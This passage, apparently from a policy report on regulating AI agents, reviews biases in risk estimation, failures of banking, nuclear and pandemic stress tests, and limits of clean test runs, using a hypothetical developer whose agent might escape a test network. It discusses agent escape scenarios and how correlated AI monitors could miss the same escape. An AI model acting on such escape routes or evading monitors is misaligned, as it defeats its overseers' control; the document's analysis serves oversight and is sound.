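A safeguard with 20 independent weak points, each with a 2% chance of failing, fails somewhere with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

The first makes a good story. The second is a long list of things that probably won't happen, and a reader is likely to underrate it.

Changing the question makes the error less common. In one version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made the error. When students also estimated the number of men over 55 first, 11% did.

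The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued from results like this that many supposed biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's programme but much less for his wish to overturn the original findings. The dispute matters little for a regulator, since both sides' evidence favours asking for counts. But a count out of 100 is no use for a rare failure. Larkfield would need to ask about 10,000 or 100,000 test campaigns, and people have much less feel for numbers that large.

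### The same event in more pieces

Adding a detail narrows an event, so its estimated probability should fall. Splitting an event into its possible forms doesn't change what the event covers, so the estimate should stay the same, but in practice it tends to rise. For example, people give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than that the person died of "natural causes".

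Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A person judging description $A$ against its alternative $B$ compares the support for each, roughly how much evidence comes to mind:

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

A more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "an agent causes an outsider a serious loss" has a support of 2 and "no outsider suffers a serious loss" has 18. The judged probability of a loss is then 2/20, or 10%. If listing the routes to a loss raises the first number to 5, the probability becomes 5/23, or about 22%. If listing the safeguards instead raises the second number to 30, the probability falls to 2/32, or about 6%, even though nothing about the agent has changed in either case.

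One objection is that people take a longer list as a hint from the experimenter that its items matter. Tversky and Koehler tested this by letting chance pick the item. Each person estimated what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's own phone number. The digit gave no hint from the experimenter, yet the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, which is another reason to ask for counts.

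Support theory does not establish which description gives the more accurate answer. Splitting can correct an estimate that was too low because people had forgotten most of the routes, but it can also keep raising the estimate once it is accurate. An engineer who never gives a route less than 1% will arrive at a total of at least about 5% for five independent routes and 39% for fifty.

Splitting a scenario into more steps can lower its estimated probability. If an engineer never gives any step more than 95%, a four-step scenario can have a probability as high as 81%, but a twenty-step version of the same scenario can't exceed 36%. A developer that wants a low estimate can therefore get one honestly by describing the accident in many steps, and a campaigner who wants a high one can list many routes to the accident. An official could ask for the estimate at two levels of detail and see how much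 it changes.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* includes an experiment on scenarios, summarised by Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities for a larger set of scenarios, which combined election results, the referendum, the economy and the level of acrimony. These added up to 1.58 on average.

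Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ones. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their scenario probabilities added up to 2.09, presumably because they could see some merit in every story.

The usual remedy is to make people adjust their numbers until they add up to 1. This did not return the foxes to their original answers, and it reduced their accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs. A small example shows how this can happen. Say that an expert at Larkfield gives a 10% chance that an agent gets out this year and 90% that none does. She then splits the first outcome into five routes and gives each of them 6%, which makes 30%. The total is now 120%. If she scales everything down in proportion, the chance of an escape becomes

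$$\frac{30}{120} = 25\%.$$

The numbers are consistent again, but the estimate is two and a half times what it was, only because she divided one side into more parts.

Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes and failed to open the minds of the hedgehogs. This is a second-hand account of one experiment on political questions, and the foxes may have originally underestimated the probability of some events that nobody had imagined. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that persuasive scenarios don't mislead open-minded people.

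### Where scenarios have helped

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In the first year, nearly 1,600 people made forecasts by survey on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

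The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2. These are the first-year averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
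| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole year, probability training worked best, followed by scenario training and then no training. The gains from training were small compared with the effect of working in a team, since even untrained teams scored 0.22 in the last week. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability course.

The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against telling incoherent stories, predicting too much change and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, it also had them examine assumptions and consider best and worst cases. So the tournament shows that scenario thinking combined with these warnings can improve forecasts a little. But it did not isolate the effect of writing scenarios, and it scored people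 on events that resolved within months, which are very different from a rare, high-impact failure.

Other experiments tested decisions instead of forecasts. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved management students' decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as gains or as losses. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked practising experts to judge long-range investments. The experts changed their judgements according to how useful an investment looked in the scenario they had just used, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer flexible options.

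The second result is partly a warning. If a single scenario moves experts towards whatever would work in it, whoever picks the scenario has a good deal of influence. But a preference for flexibility is useful when nobody knows the probabilities. At Larkfield, it would favour a second way to cut off the network, which helps whichever route the agent takes.

### The 30% claim about pre-mortems

People who recommend pre-mortems often say that the method finds 30% more causes of failure. The figure became popular through a 2007 article by the psychologist Gary Klein, who wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

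In that study, people explained imagined events that were either certain or merely possible, and set in either the past or the future. The number and kind of reasons they gave depended on whether the event was certain, while its position in time made little difference. The study didn't measure whether the reasons were correct or test teams reviewing their own projects.

A longer list still helps when the purpose is to find failures, because someone can check each item. The useful part of the instruction is apparently "the test has failed", so a facilitator needn't spend time on the date. But going from ten reasons to thirteen doesn't mean Larkfield has found 30% more of its real problems. People who have just spent ten minutes explaining a disaster are also badly placed to estimate its probability, for the reasons in support theory.

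### Who writes, who estimates, and in what order

Together the experiments suggest an order of work for Larkfield, though they support the separate steps better than the whole sequence.

1. Two or three estimators who haven't read any scenario write down how many of 10,000 test campaigns would end in a serious loss to an outsider. They keep the number.
2. Two groups of people who know the work, including the contractor's technician, list failures separately. They merge the lists before anyone puts a figure on "any other route".
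3. The writers turn the most important failures into detailed scenarios, which they use to find and repair weaknesses.
4. The estimators get only the bare steps, without the bookkeeper or the contractor's motive. Each of them works alone, then they compare reasons and revise.
5. Somebody compares the new total with the number from the first step.

The first step takes five minutes and is easy to skip. Larkfield's four-step calculation gave 0.04 serious losses in 400 campaigns, or one in 10,000. If the estimators had written "ten in 10,000" before they saw any steps, there would be a tenfold gap to explain. The calculation might leave out most of the routes to a serious loss, or the first guess might have been made without much thought. Scaling the two numbers until they agree would hide the gap without explaining it.

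Having different people write the scenario and make the estimates, as Carpenter and colleagues proposed, deals with the writers' attachment to their story. But a vivid account of the weekend can mislead an underwriter who reads it as easily as the person who wrote it, so the estimators should see only the steps, without the narrative.

Averaging separate estimates helps too. According to Collins, the average hedgehog forecast in Tetlock's data was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. A language model could quickly supply another list of failures, with little harm if people check each item. Using one to make estimates is riskier, because the simulated experts' figures in SaferAI's ransomware study were much lower than the human experts' figures.

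An official can use the first step as well, by writing down a rough estimate before opening Larkfield's file.

### From students and mechanics to AI specialists

Many of the people in these experiments were students answering questions they had no reason to care about. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, so a rate such as 58% does not measure how often people make the error at work.

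Expertise seems to reduce the biases without removing them. The mechanics did better than other people but still missed half of what they should have noticed. Advanced training in statistics helped people when they could compare the two events directly, but hardly at all when they saw only one version, as someone reading a developer's file usually does. Tetlock's experts had 12 years of experience on average, but neither experience nor forecasting in their own field made their forecasts more accurate.

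Some direct evidence also comes from a large survey of AI experts, in which Grace and colleagues found that answers about the future of AI varied considerably with the phrasing of the question. The questions were about broad forecasts, whereas an engineer considering the failure of a particular alarm can check logs and run a trial.

AI specialists are probably worse placed than the mechanics to judge the steps that nobody can test, because mechanics find out what was wrong with the car. Unlike the students, the specialists may also have a product that depends on the answer.

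## How stress tests and exercises have done in banking, nuclear power and public health

Banks, nuclear plants and health services have several times tested themselves and then faced a real crisis, which experiments on students and forecasters can't reproduce. The results were mostly poor. In some cases, nobody had tested the scenario that came true. In others, people had tested something close to it, but with a wrong model of the consequences. In the rest, somebody gave a reasonably accurate warning, but too little was done. The difference should matter to an AI regulator because a missing scenario calls for more imagination, a wrong model for better measurement, and an ignored warning for deadlines and the power to enforce them.

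### Scenarios that nobody tested

In 2022 the Federal Reserve tested how large American banks would cope with a severe recession. It concluded that they could absorb more than $600 billion in losses, and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.4% to no lower than 9.7% (Federal Reserve, 2022). (The ratio compares shareholders' money with the bank's assets, weighted by risk.) The severe scenario assumed that interest rates on US government debt would fall and stay very low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023). Rates actually rose steeply, and Fortune (2023) complained that the Fed's severe scenario had missed that possibility completely.

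Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together these withdrawals would have been about 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

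SVB had never taken the Fed's stress test. The Federal Reserve's review found that its first was due in 2024 and would have come in 2020 if the rules had not been relaxed. An earlier test might not have exposed the bank's problems, because a scenario in which rates fell would have shown its bonds gaining value. After 2018, SVB was also no longer required to run its own tests. The review suggests that it might have spotted its weaknesses if it had still had to run them, with scenarios suited to its unusual business.

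The run on SVB was also faster than any that people had experienced. In 2008 Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days, an average of roughly $1.2 billion a day each. SVB lost more than 30 times that on its worst day. Anyone who had included such a run in a scenario in 2021 would have struggled to persuade colleagues that it was plausible.

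Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European stress test of July 2011 with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the severe scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. By October the Belgian and French governments were breaking it up, and with Luxembourg they agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing. The test measured whether losses would use up a bank's capital and left out the possibility that nobody would lend to it.

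After an embarrassing stress test in 2010, Europe promised a more credible one for 2011. But that year's scenario assumed a 15% fall in share prices, compared with 20% the year before, according to City A.M.'s *EU stress tests easier than 2010*. The definition of capital did become stricter. Wolf Street's blog post *Not Helpful for Crushed European Bank Stocks* lists Bankia and Banco Popular as other banks that failed shortly after passing. The post draws on the European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019), an audit of the 2018 test that criticised officials for excluding certain risky banks and giving too little weight to some systemic risks.

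Officials keep choosing mild scenarios partly because they take them from history. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with a large number of real banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of scenarios based on past data were milder than what followed. Politics probably plays a part too, since a government that can't afford to rescue its banks gains little by announcing that they would fail.

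Britain's public health planning had a similar gap. The 2017 National Risk Register estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease would cause up to 100 deaths, and treated pandemic flu as a separate and far more serious threat. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's flu strategy dated from 2011 and was mostly about coping with an outbreak, so officials had done little planning for mass contact tracing or a national lockdown.

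In February 2016, health officials worked through an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in a smaller exercise called Exercise Alice, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Britain therefore had a coronavirus scenario, but it had little influence on the national plan.

### Models that were wrong

The best-documented failure of a regulator's model is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in 2008. Their regulator spent almost a decade developing the test to decide how much capital they needed. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters through June 2008. The government took them over that September, and the rescue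 eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the test's model of the most common type of mortgage to find out what had gone wrong. The scenario was part of the problem, because it took its house prices from a slump in the American South in the 1980s. Prices in the scenario fell 11% from peak to trough, while actual prices fell 18%. Worse, the scenario had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new loans are at growing risk of default.

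But a better scenario alone would not have fixed the test. When Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it still predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The real figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The regulator had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. Borrowers with very small deposits were about four times as likely to default as those with large ones in the old data, but 16 times as likely by the end of 2008.

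Just refitting the model every quarter would have cut its errors by about half during the housing bust. With extra information such as credit scores, the regulator would have seen a shortage of capital a year earlier. If it had also known how far house prices would fall, it would have seen the shortage by the end of 2006. Nobody had that scenario at the time, so this last result is the least useful guide to what the regulator should have done.

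Frame and colleagues suggest that nobody updated the model because the law required the regulator to publish the whole test, including every equation, so any significant change would have meant a lot of administrative work. The test also assumed that the companies would take on no new business, so it covered only the loans they already had. But their failure came mainly from loans made in 2007 and 2008.

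In the European stress test of July 2010, only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, although some analysts had expected up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. The newspaper reported that Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million. By December, Ireland was struggling with the cost of rescuing its banks, and European ministers had approved an €85 billion aid package. DW (2010) quoted critics who called the tests a placebo. Olli Rehn, the commissioner responsible, defended the test and called Ireland a one-off, according to EUobserver.

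In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a much harsher test with outside consultants and found that Allied Irish Banks needed €13.3 billion in capital. Eight months of bad news explain some of the difference between the two results, but the bank already held most of the property loans in July 2010. Under the earlier test, it could assume far smaller losses on them.

New products are hard to model because they have no history of failure. Before the financial crisis, analysts commonly assumed that bonds backed by bundles of loans would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, reran a stress test based on this assumption for early 2007. They used the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as that in the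 worst year since 1990. For every rating except the safest, the real losses were still much worse. The scenario looked absurdly severe but was too mild, because the loan-backed bonds did not behave like company bonds.

### Why these tests make poor early warnings

Borio and colleagues know of no pre-2008 stress test of a whole financial system that identified the growing danger. One of their examples is Iceland. The International Monetary Fund reported on 19 August 2008 that stress tests suggested the country's banks were resilient, but the three largest collapsed within two months.

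They think this will keep happening, for reasons that go beyond careless scenarios. Most of the models are roughly linear, so doubling the shock doubles the damage. In a real crisis, losses force banks to sell assets, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices cause more losses. Suppose an initial 10% fall in prices leads to further falls, each $r$ times as large as the one before. The total is

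$$10\% \times (1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{10\%}{1 - r}.$$

With no feedback, $r$ is 0 and the shock lowers prices by 10%. The same shock lowers them by 20% if $r$ is 0.5 and by 50% if $r$ is 0.8. (These figures are invented and the formula is a simplification.) A tester who leaves out the feedback has to assume an enormous shock to produce serious damage, and colleagues then dismiss the shock as unrealistic.

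Evidence from 43 banking crises in 30 countries supports the point about ordinary shocks. The crises generally began before economic output had fallen much, whereas most stress tests assume that a deep recession comes first.

Banks also look unusually strong at the start of a test run just before a crisis, because profits are high, few borrowers default and markets are calm. People are least willing to listen to warnings then. The gap between two short-term interest rates, a measure of distrust between banks, had usually been 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points but rose above 3 points in the crisis. Borio and colleagues ask who would have taken a test seriously if it had assumed such a large gap beforehand.

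Some evidence favors the tests. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, found that the losses projected in American and European tests compared well with estimates based on market prices. The paper points to a different weakness, the official risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against each kind of asset. European banks could treat most euro-area government bonds as risk-free, which helped Dexia look safe.

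Banking regulators also tried using scenarios to estimate rare losses, but gave up. From the mid-2000s the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let some banks calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Each bank had to estimate the annual loss it should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. No bank has records going back that far, so banks combined data on their own and other banks' losses with scenario workshops and judgements about their internal controls.

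Two similar banks could then get very different answers. If one workshop put the worst plausible rogue-trading loss at €500 million and another put it at €2 billion, nobody could tell from the data which was right, and the first bank saved money. The Committee proposed withdrawing the approach in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017, complaining that the models were too complex and the results hard to compare. It replaced the models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. This ended only the use of scenarios to produce a number that affects a firm's costs, and banks still use scenarios to look for weaknesses.

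### Warnings that changed too little

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan opened in 1971 with protection against a 3.1-metre tsunami, a height based on a tsunami from Chile that had reached a nearby port in 1960. Its owner, TEPCO, raised the assumed height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami reached about 14 to 15 metres at the plant. It flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

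TEPCO had considered this scenario before the disaster. In 2008 its engineers calculated what would happen if a great earthquake struck off the coast by Fukushima, as a government panel had said was possible, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and left the plant's defences as they were. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

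The panel's view was disputed, and a sea wall of that height would have taken years to build, though waterproof doors or a generator on higher ground would have been quicker. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the warning was good enough to act on. One ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen in 2022, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it didn't think they could have been expected to foresee such a wave.

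More than 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. The scenario began seven weeks into a flu pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 additional deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 the government had finished work on eight of them. Staff had moved to other tasks, including preparations for leaving the EU without a deal.

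One concern at Cygnus was whether care services could look after the patients that hospitals would need to discharge. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes. Nobody can say how many lives a better plan would have saved, and some of the 22 lessons were specific to flu. Because the exercise started in week seven, participants didn't practise the weeks in which officials might have contained the disease, so acting on every lesson would still have left that gap. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings within three months and an action plan within six.

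The American exercise Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, simulated an outbreak of a flu virus from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Both problems recurred in 2020. The Inquiry's criticism of Cygnus, that the problems it found went unfixed for years, hardly applies here, because Covid-19 appeared about four months after the exercise ended. A government could have settled who was in charge in that time, but no government could have built a mask industry.

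Silicon Valley Bank received many warnings before it failed. In November 2021 supervisors criticised the design of its tests for a run on deposits, and a year later they criticised its modelling of interest rates. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests, and managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. Earlier that year, when the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, managers responded by changing their assumptions about how long customers would leave their money there. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

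Supervisors were also slow to act. They had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and a new team was reluctant to overturn a recent rating. In December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve review, that team warned senior officials in a memo that the bank might have to sell its bonds at a loss. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank closed. The review describes their approach as too deliberative and too focused on gathering more evidence.

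Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the US Senate, thinks the sophisticated tests were all unnecessary because the bank's ordinary regulatory reports showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it's a fair criticism of supervisors who wait for a model to confirm what the accounts show.

### Tests and exercises that seem to have helped

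The main success in banking came after the crisis had begun. In early 2009 US officials tested the 19 largest banking groups and published the results for each. Ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and nine of those had covered their shortfalls by November. Frame and colleagues report that people widely regarded the test as credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty. They attribute much of this to the Treasury's promise to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

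The scenario wasn't particularly harsh. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%. Share prices had also started to recover two months before the results came out, so the test wasn't the only reason confidence returned. It probably helped that officials could announce bad news and a remedy on the same day.

Borio and colleagues expect tests to work better in such conditions because everyone can see where the losses are coming from, which makes it easier to choose a relevant scenario, and because risk managers have more influence than the people who want to expand the business. They also see side benefits in testing at any time, since a test gives economists, supervisors and loan officers a common language and reveals which data are missing.

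After Fukushima, 17 European countries tested their nuclear plants. Operators assessed how each plant would cope with earthquakes and floods, national regulators reviewed the assessments, and teams from other countries checked the reviews. Most usefully, operators had to assume they had lost electrical power and cooling, one safeguard after another, however unlikely that was. They then worked out how long they had before the fuel was damaged and what they could do in that time.

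Nearly every plant needed improvements, such as mobile generators or better instruments, and the European Commission estimated the total cost at €10 billion to €25 billion. The stress test mostly left out terrorist attacks and deliberate aircraft crashes. No European plant has since faced anything like the Fukushima tsunami, so the evidence that the programme worked is limited to equipment bought and weaknesses repaired.

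Research on emergency exercises has a similar limitation. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the research for the health sector. Participants generally reported knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards, and exercises often revealed gaps in plans. But researchers had seldom followed an organisation into a real emergency to see whether it performed better. Participants' confidence is weak evidence of better performance, since a badly designed exercise can raise it too.

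In December 2019, South Korea's disease-control agency worked through a scenario in which a family returned from China with pneumonia from an unknown coronavirus. When the real virus arrived a few weeks later, the exercise helped the agency develop a test and a way of finding cases quickly, Reuters reported in March 2020. But South Korea had also changed its laws and laboratories after a MERS outbreak in 2015, so one can't separate the effect of the exercise from that of the earlier outbreak.

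### The disasters that didn't happen

All these cases come from a biased sample. People write long reports about institutions that passed a test and then collapsed, but rarely about those that found a weakness, fixed it and went a decade without a crisis.

The 2011 tsunami is unusual because it struck several nuclear plants at once:

| Plant | Protection | Height of the water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
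| Fukushima Daiichi | Main site about 10 m above sea level | About 14–15 m | Three meltdowns |
| Onagawa | Main site about 14.8 m above sea level | About 13 m | Safe shutdown |
| Tokai Daini | Wall around the cooling pumps, raised from 4.9 m to 6.1 m | About 5.4 m | Safe shutdown, after losing one of three emergency generators |

Onagawa's designers had allowed for large tsunamis from the distant past. The operator of Tokai Daini had raised its wall after the local government published a new tsunami estimate, and had nearly finished sealing it when the tsunami hit. Without that work, the plant might have lost all three generators. Tokai is much less well known than Fukushima, but it is about the best evidence there is that acting on a scenario can prevent a disaster.

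In an invented example, each of 100 plants has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, so about ten disasters would be expected over ten years. If a stress test led to repairs that halved the risk, about five would be expected. Newspapers would report those five disasters at plants that had passed the test, but nobody could identify the plants where the test had prevented one. To find out whether the test worked, someone would need to compare these plants with a similar group that hadn't taken it.

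The survival of banks that pass a stress test is also weak evidence that the test works, because most banks survive most years without one. Of the 91 banks in the 2010 European test, 84 passed, and most of those are still in business.

Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. In June 2022 Fed staff listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. The Federal Reserve notes that SVB was on the list and was bigger than any bank ranked above it. A supervisor who had acted against every bank on the list would have caught SVB, but would also have spent a lot of effort on banks that survived. That doesn't excuse taking seven months over a draft, because the supervisors had much more evidence of problems at SVB than its place on the list.

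### What carries over to AI

AI developers don't have decades of loss data or an agreed model of how their systems fail. Frame and colleagues needed the outcomes of millions of mortgages to show that refitting the mortgage model would have halved its errors. Nobody can run that check for catastrophes caused by AI agents. Banks with long records of fraud and computer failures couldn't turn scenarios into comparable capital figures, so a regulator shouldn't let a developer's estimate of a rare disaster decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

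The EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one resembles the comparison with company bonds. The exemption is reasonable when the two models fail in similar ways. But analysts also had sensible reasons for treating two bonds with the same rating alike, and they discovered the difference only in the crisis. An official could ask the developer for evidence, beyond similar scores, that the new model fails like the old one.

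The regulator's stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac assumed that the companies would take on no new business, and developers can make a similar mistake when they test AI agents. The loans that ruined the two companies didn't exist when the regulator ran most of its tests. A developer that tests an agent with today's tools likewise learns little about the agent its customers will be using in six months, with access to their email and bank accounts. The developer should repeat the test when the tools or the number of agents change, as well as when it trains a new model.

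Fast growth causes problems for supervisors as well as firms. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, but officials still relied on ratings from when it was smaller, and the rules did not require its first stress test until 2024. The AI Act gives older models extra time to comply, which could leave a similar gap. A good rating for an earlier model should count for little if the new one is much more capable.

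Regulators can borrow from nuclear power the practice of assuming that the safeguards have failed, which requires no loss data or probability estimates. Larkfield can assume that its isolation check, alarm and stop button have all failed, then work out how long an agent would have and what staff could still do. The method works less well when nobody knows what the agent would do next. Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor heats up without cooling, but they may not be able to predict whether an agent would stay on one server over a weekend or spread to a hundred.

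The American bank stress test of 2009 suggests that regulators should have a remedy ready before they announce that anyone has failed. In AI, the remedy could be a smaller test or a reduced set of tools until the developer fixes the fault. If officials can only ban a model or ignore the result, they will be tempted to choose an easy scenario, as European banking officials seem to have done.

If Borio and colleagues are right about timing, the months after the agent break-ins of 2026 are a good time to test for escapes, because the danger is familiar. By the same reasoning, those tests will probably be weakest on whatever goes wrong next, just as Britain's pandemic planners knew a great deal about flu but were less prepared for Covid-19.

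AI developers can record near misses more easily than the nuclear industry can. Each time Larkfield's isolation check finds a live connection before a test, it may have prevented an intrusion, and the finding is logged. Larkfield could report how often this happens and what staff did about it, which would give an official some evidence about disasters that may have been averted.

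## What clean tests can show about rare failures

A log of near misses is evidence only if it has entries. Suppose Larkfield runs an agent 10,000 times on a mock network and the agent never leaves the scope of the test. A developer would probably put that result on the first page of its file. The result rules something out, but less than most readers would guess.

### The rule of three

Say that the agent goes out of scope in a fraction $p$ of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

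$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a run of $n$ tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. A clean record therefore puts an upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

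| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in about 3,300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in about 33,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

After 10,000 clean runs, a product that people use a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the developer needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure.

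Larkfield's risk model put the rate of serious losses at one in 10,000 test campaigns. To support that figure from its record alone, the company would need 30,000 campaigns without a serious loss, which would take 75 years at 400 campaigns a year.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers had this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

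They asked what an observer with no other information could conclude from a period of perfect working. Under their assumptions, if software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a test without failures, the observer can give only even odds that the system will run for as long again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would require a failure-free test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

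An observer who already has good reason to trust the software can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software needs an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test covers 1,000 hours. An observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test must have put it at about 46% before.

The belief held before testing needs evidence too. A developer might point out that its last ten projects all met their targets. Starting from ignorance, the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For ten projects this is 92%, so the chance of failure is still 8%. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between pieces of software. Mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the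 software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most common faults show up first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to failure rose less than fourfold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

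Testing safeguards separately could let a developer support a very low combined failure rate without running millions of trials, but only if the safeguards fail independently. About 3,000 clean trials of each of two alarms would support a miss rate of one escape in 1,000 for each. If their failures were independent, both would miss one escape in a million. When researchers had separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions together were more reliable than one alone, but much less reliable than independence would imply. An input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others. Two AI monitors with similar training might likewise miss the same escape.

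Almost 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by their main argument. They said that the limit on credible claims depends on the system and the evidence available, and denied having fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computers had also made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test set-up and the method used to check each result.

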